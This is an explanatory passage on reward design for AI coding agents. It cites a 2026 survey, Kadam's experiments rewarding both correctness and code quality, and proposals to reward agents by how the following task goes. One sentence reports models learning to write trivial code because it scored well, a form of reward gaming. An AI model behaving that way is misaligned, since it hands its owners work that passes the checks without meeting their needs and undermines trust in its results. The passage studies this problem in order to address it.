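Training could prevent agents from writing faults. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey of training methods, reports that systems learning to fix software issues are mostly rewarded for passing tests. Such a system gets the same reward for writing a fourth copy of the discount rule as for reusing the first.

Kadam trained two open models to write better code, using three methods. Reinforcement learning that rewarded both correctness and quality removed about 14 maintainability warnings per thousand lines. But on measures that didn't depend on the analyzer that produced those warnings, the trained models did about as well as the untrained ones did when the best of four attempts was kept. Kadam's review of 628 studies also found cases in which models learned to write trivial code because it scored well.

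Basing an agent's reward on how the next task goes would bring it closer to what the owner wants. After one agent finishes a change, another could attempt the following one, and the first would get a higher reward if the second succeeded with little work. Every training example would then take several extra runs, and no published experiment appears to have tried this on long sequences of changes. Thillen and colleagues suggest using developers' real refactorings as a training signal instead. They note that OpenAI has said it trains its models on large refactoring tasks, but it hasn't disclosed how it evaluates them, so outsiders can't tell how much the training helps.
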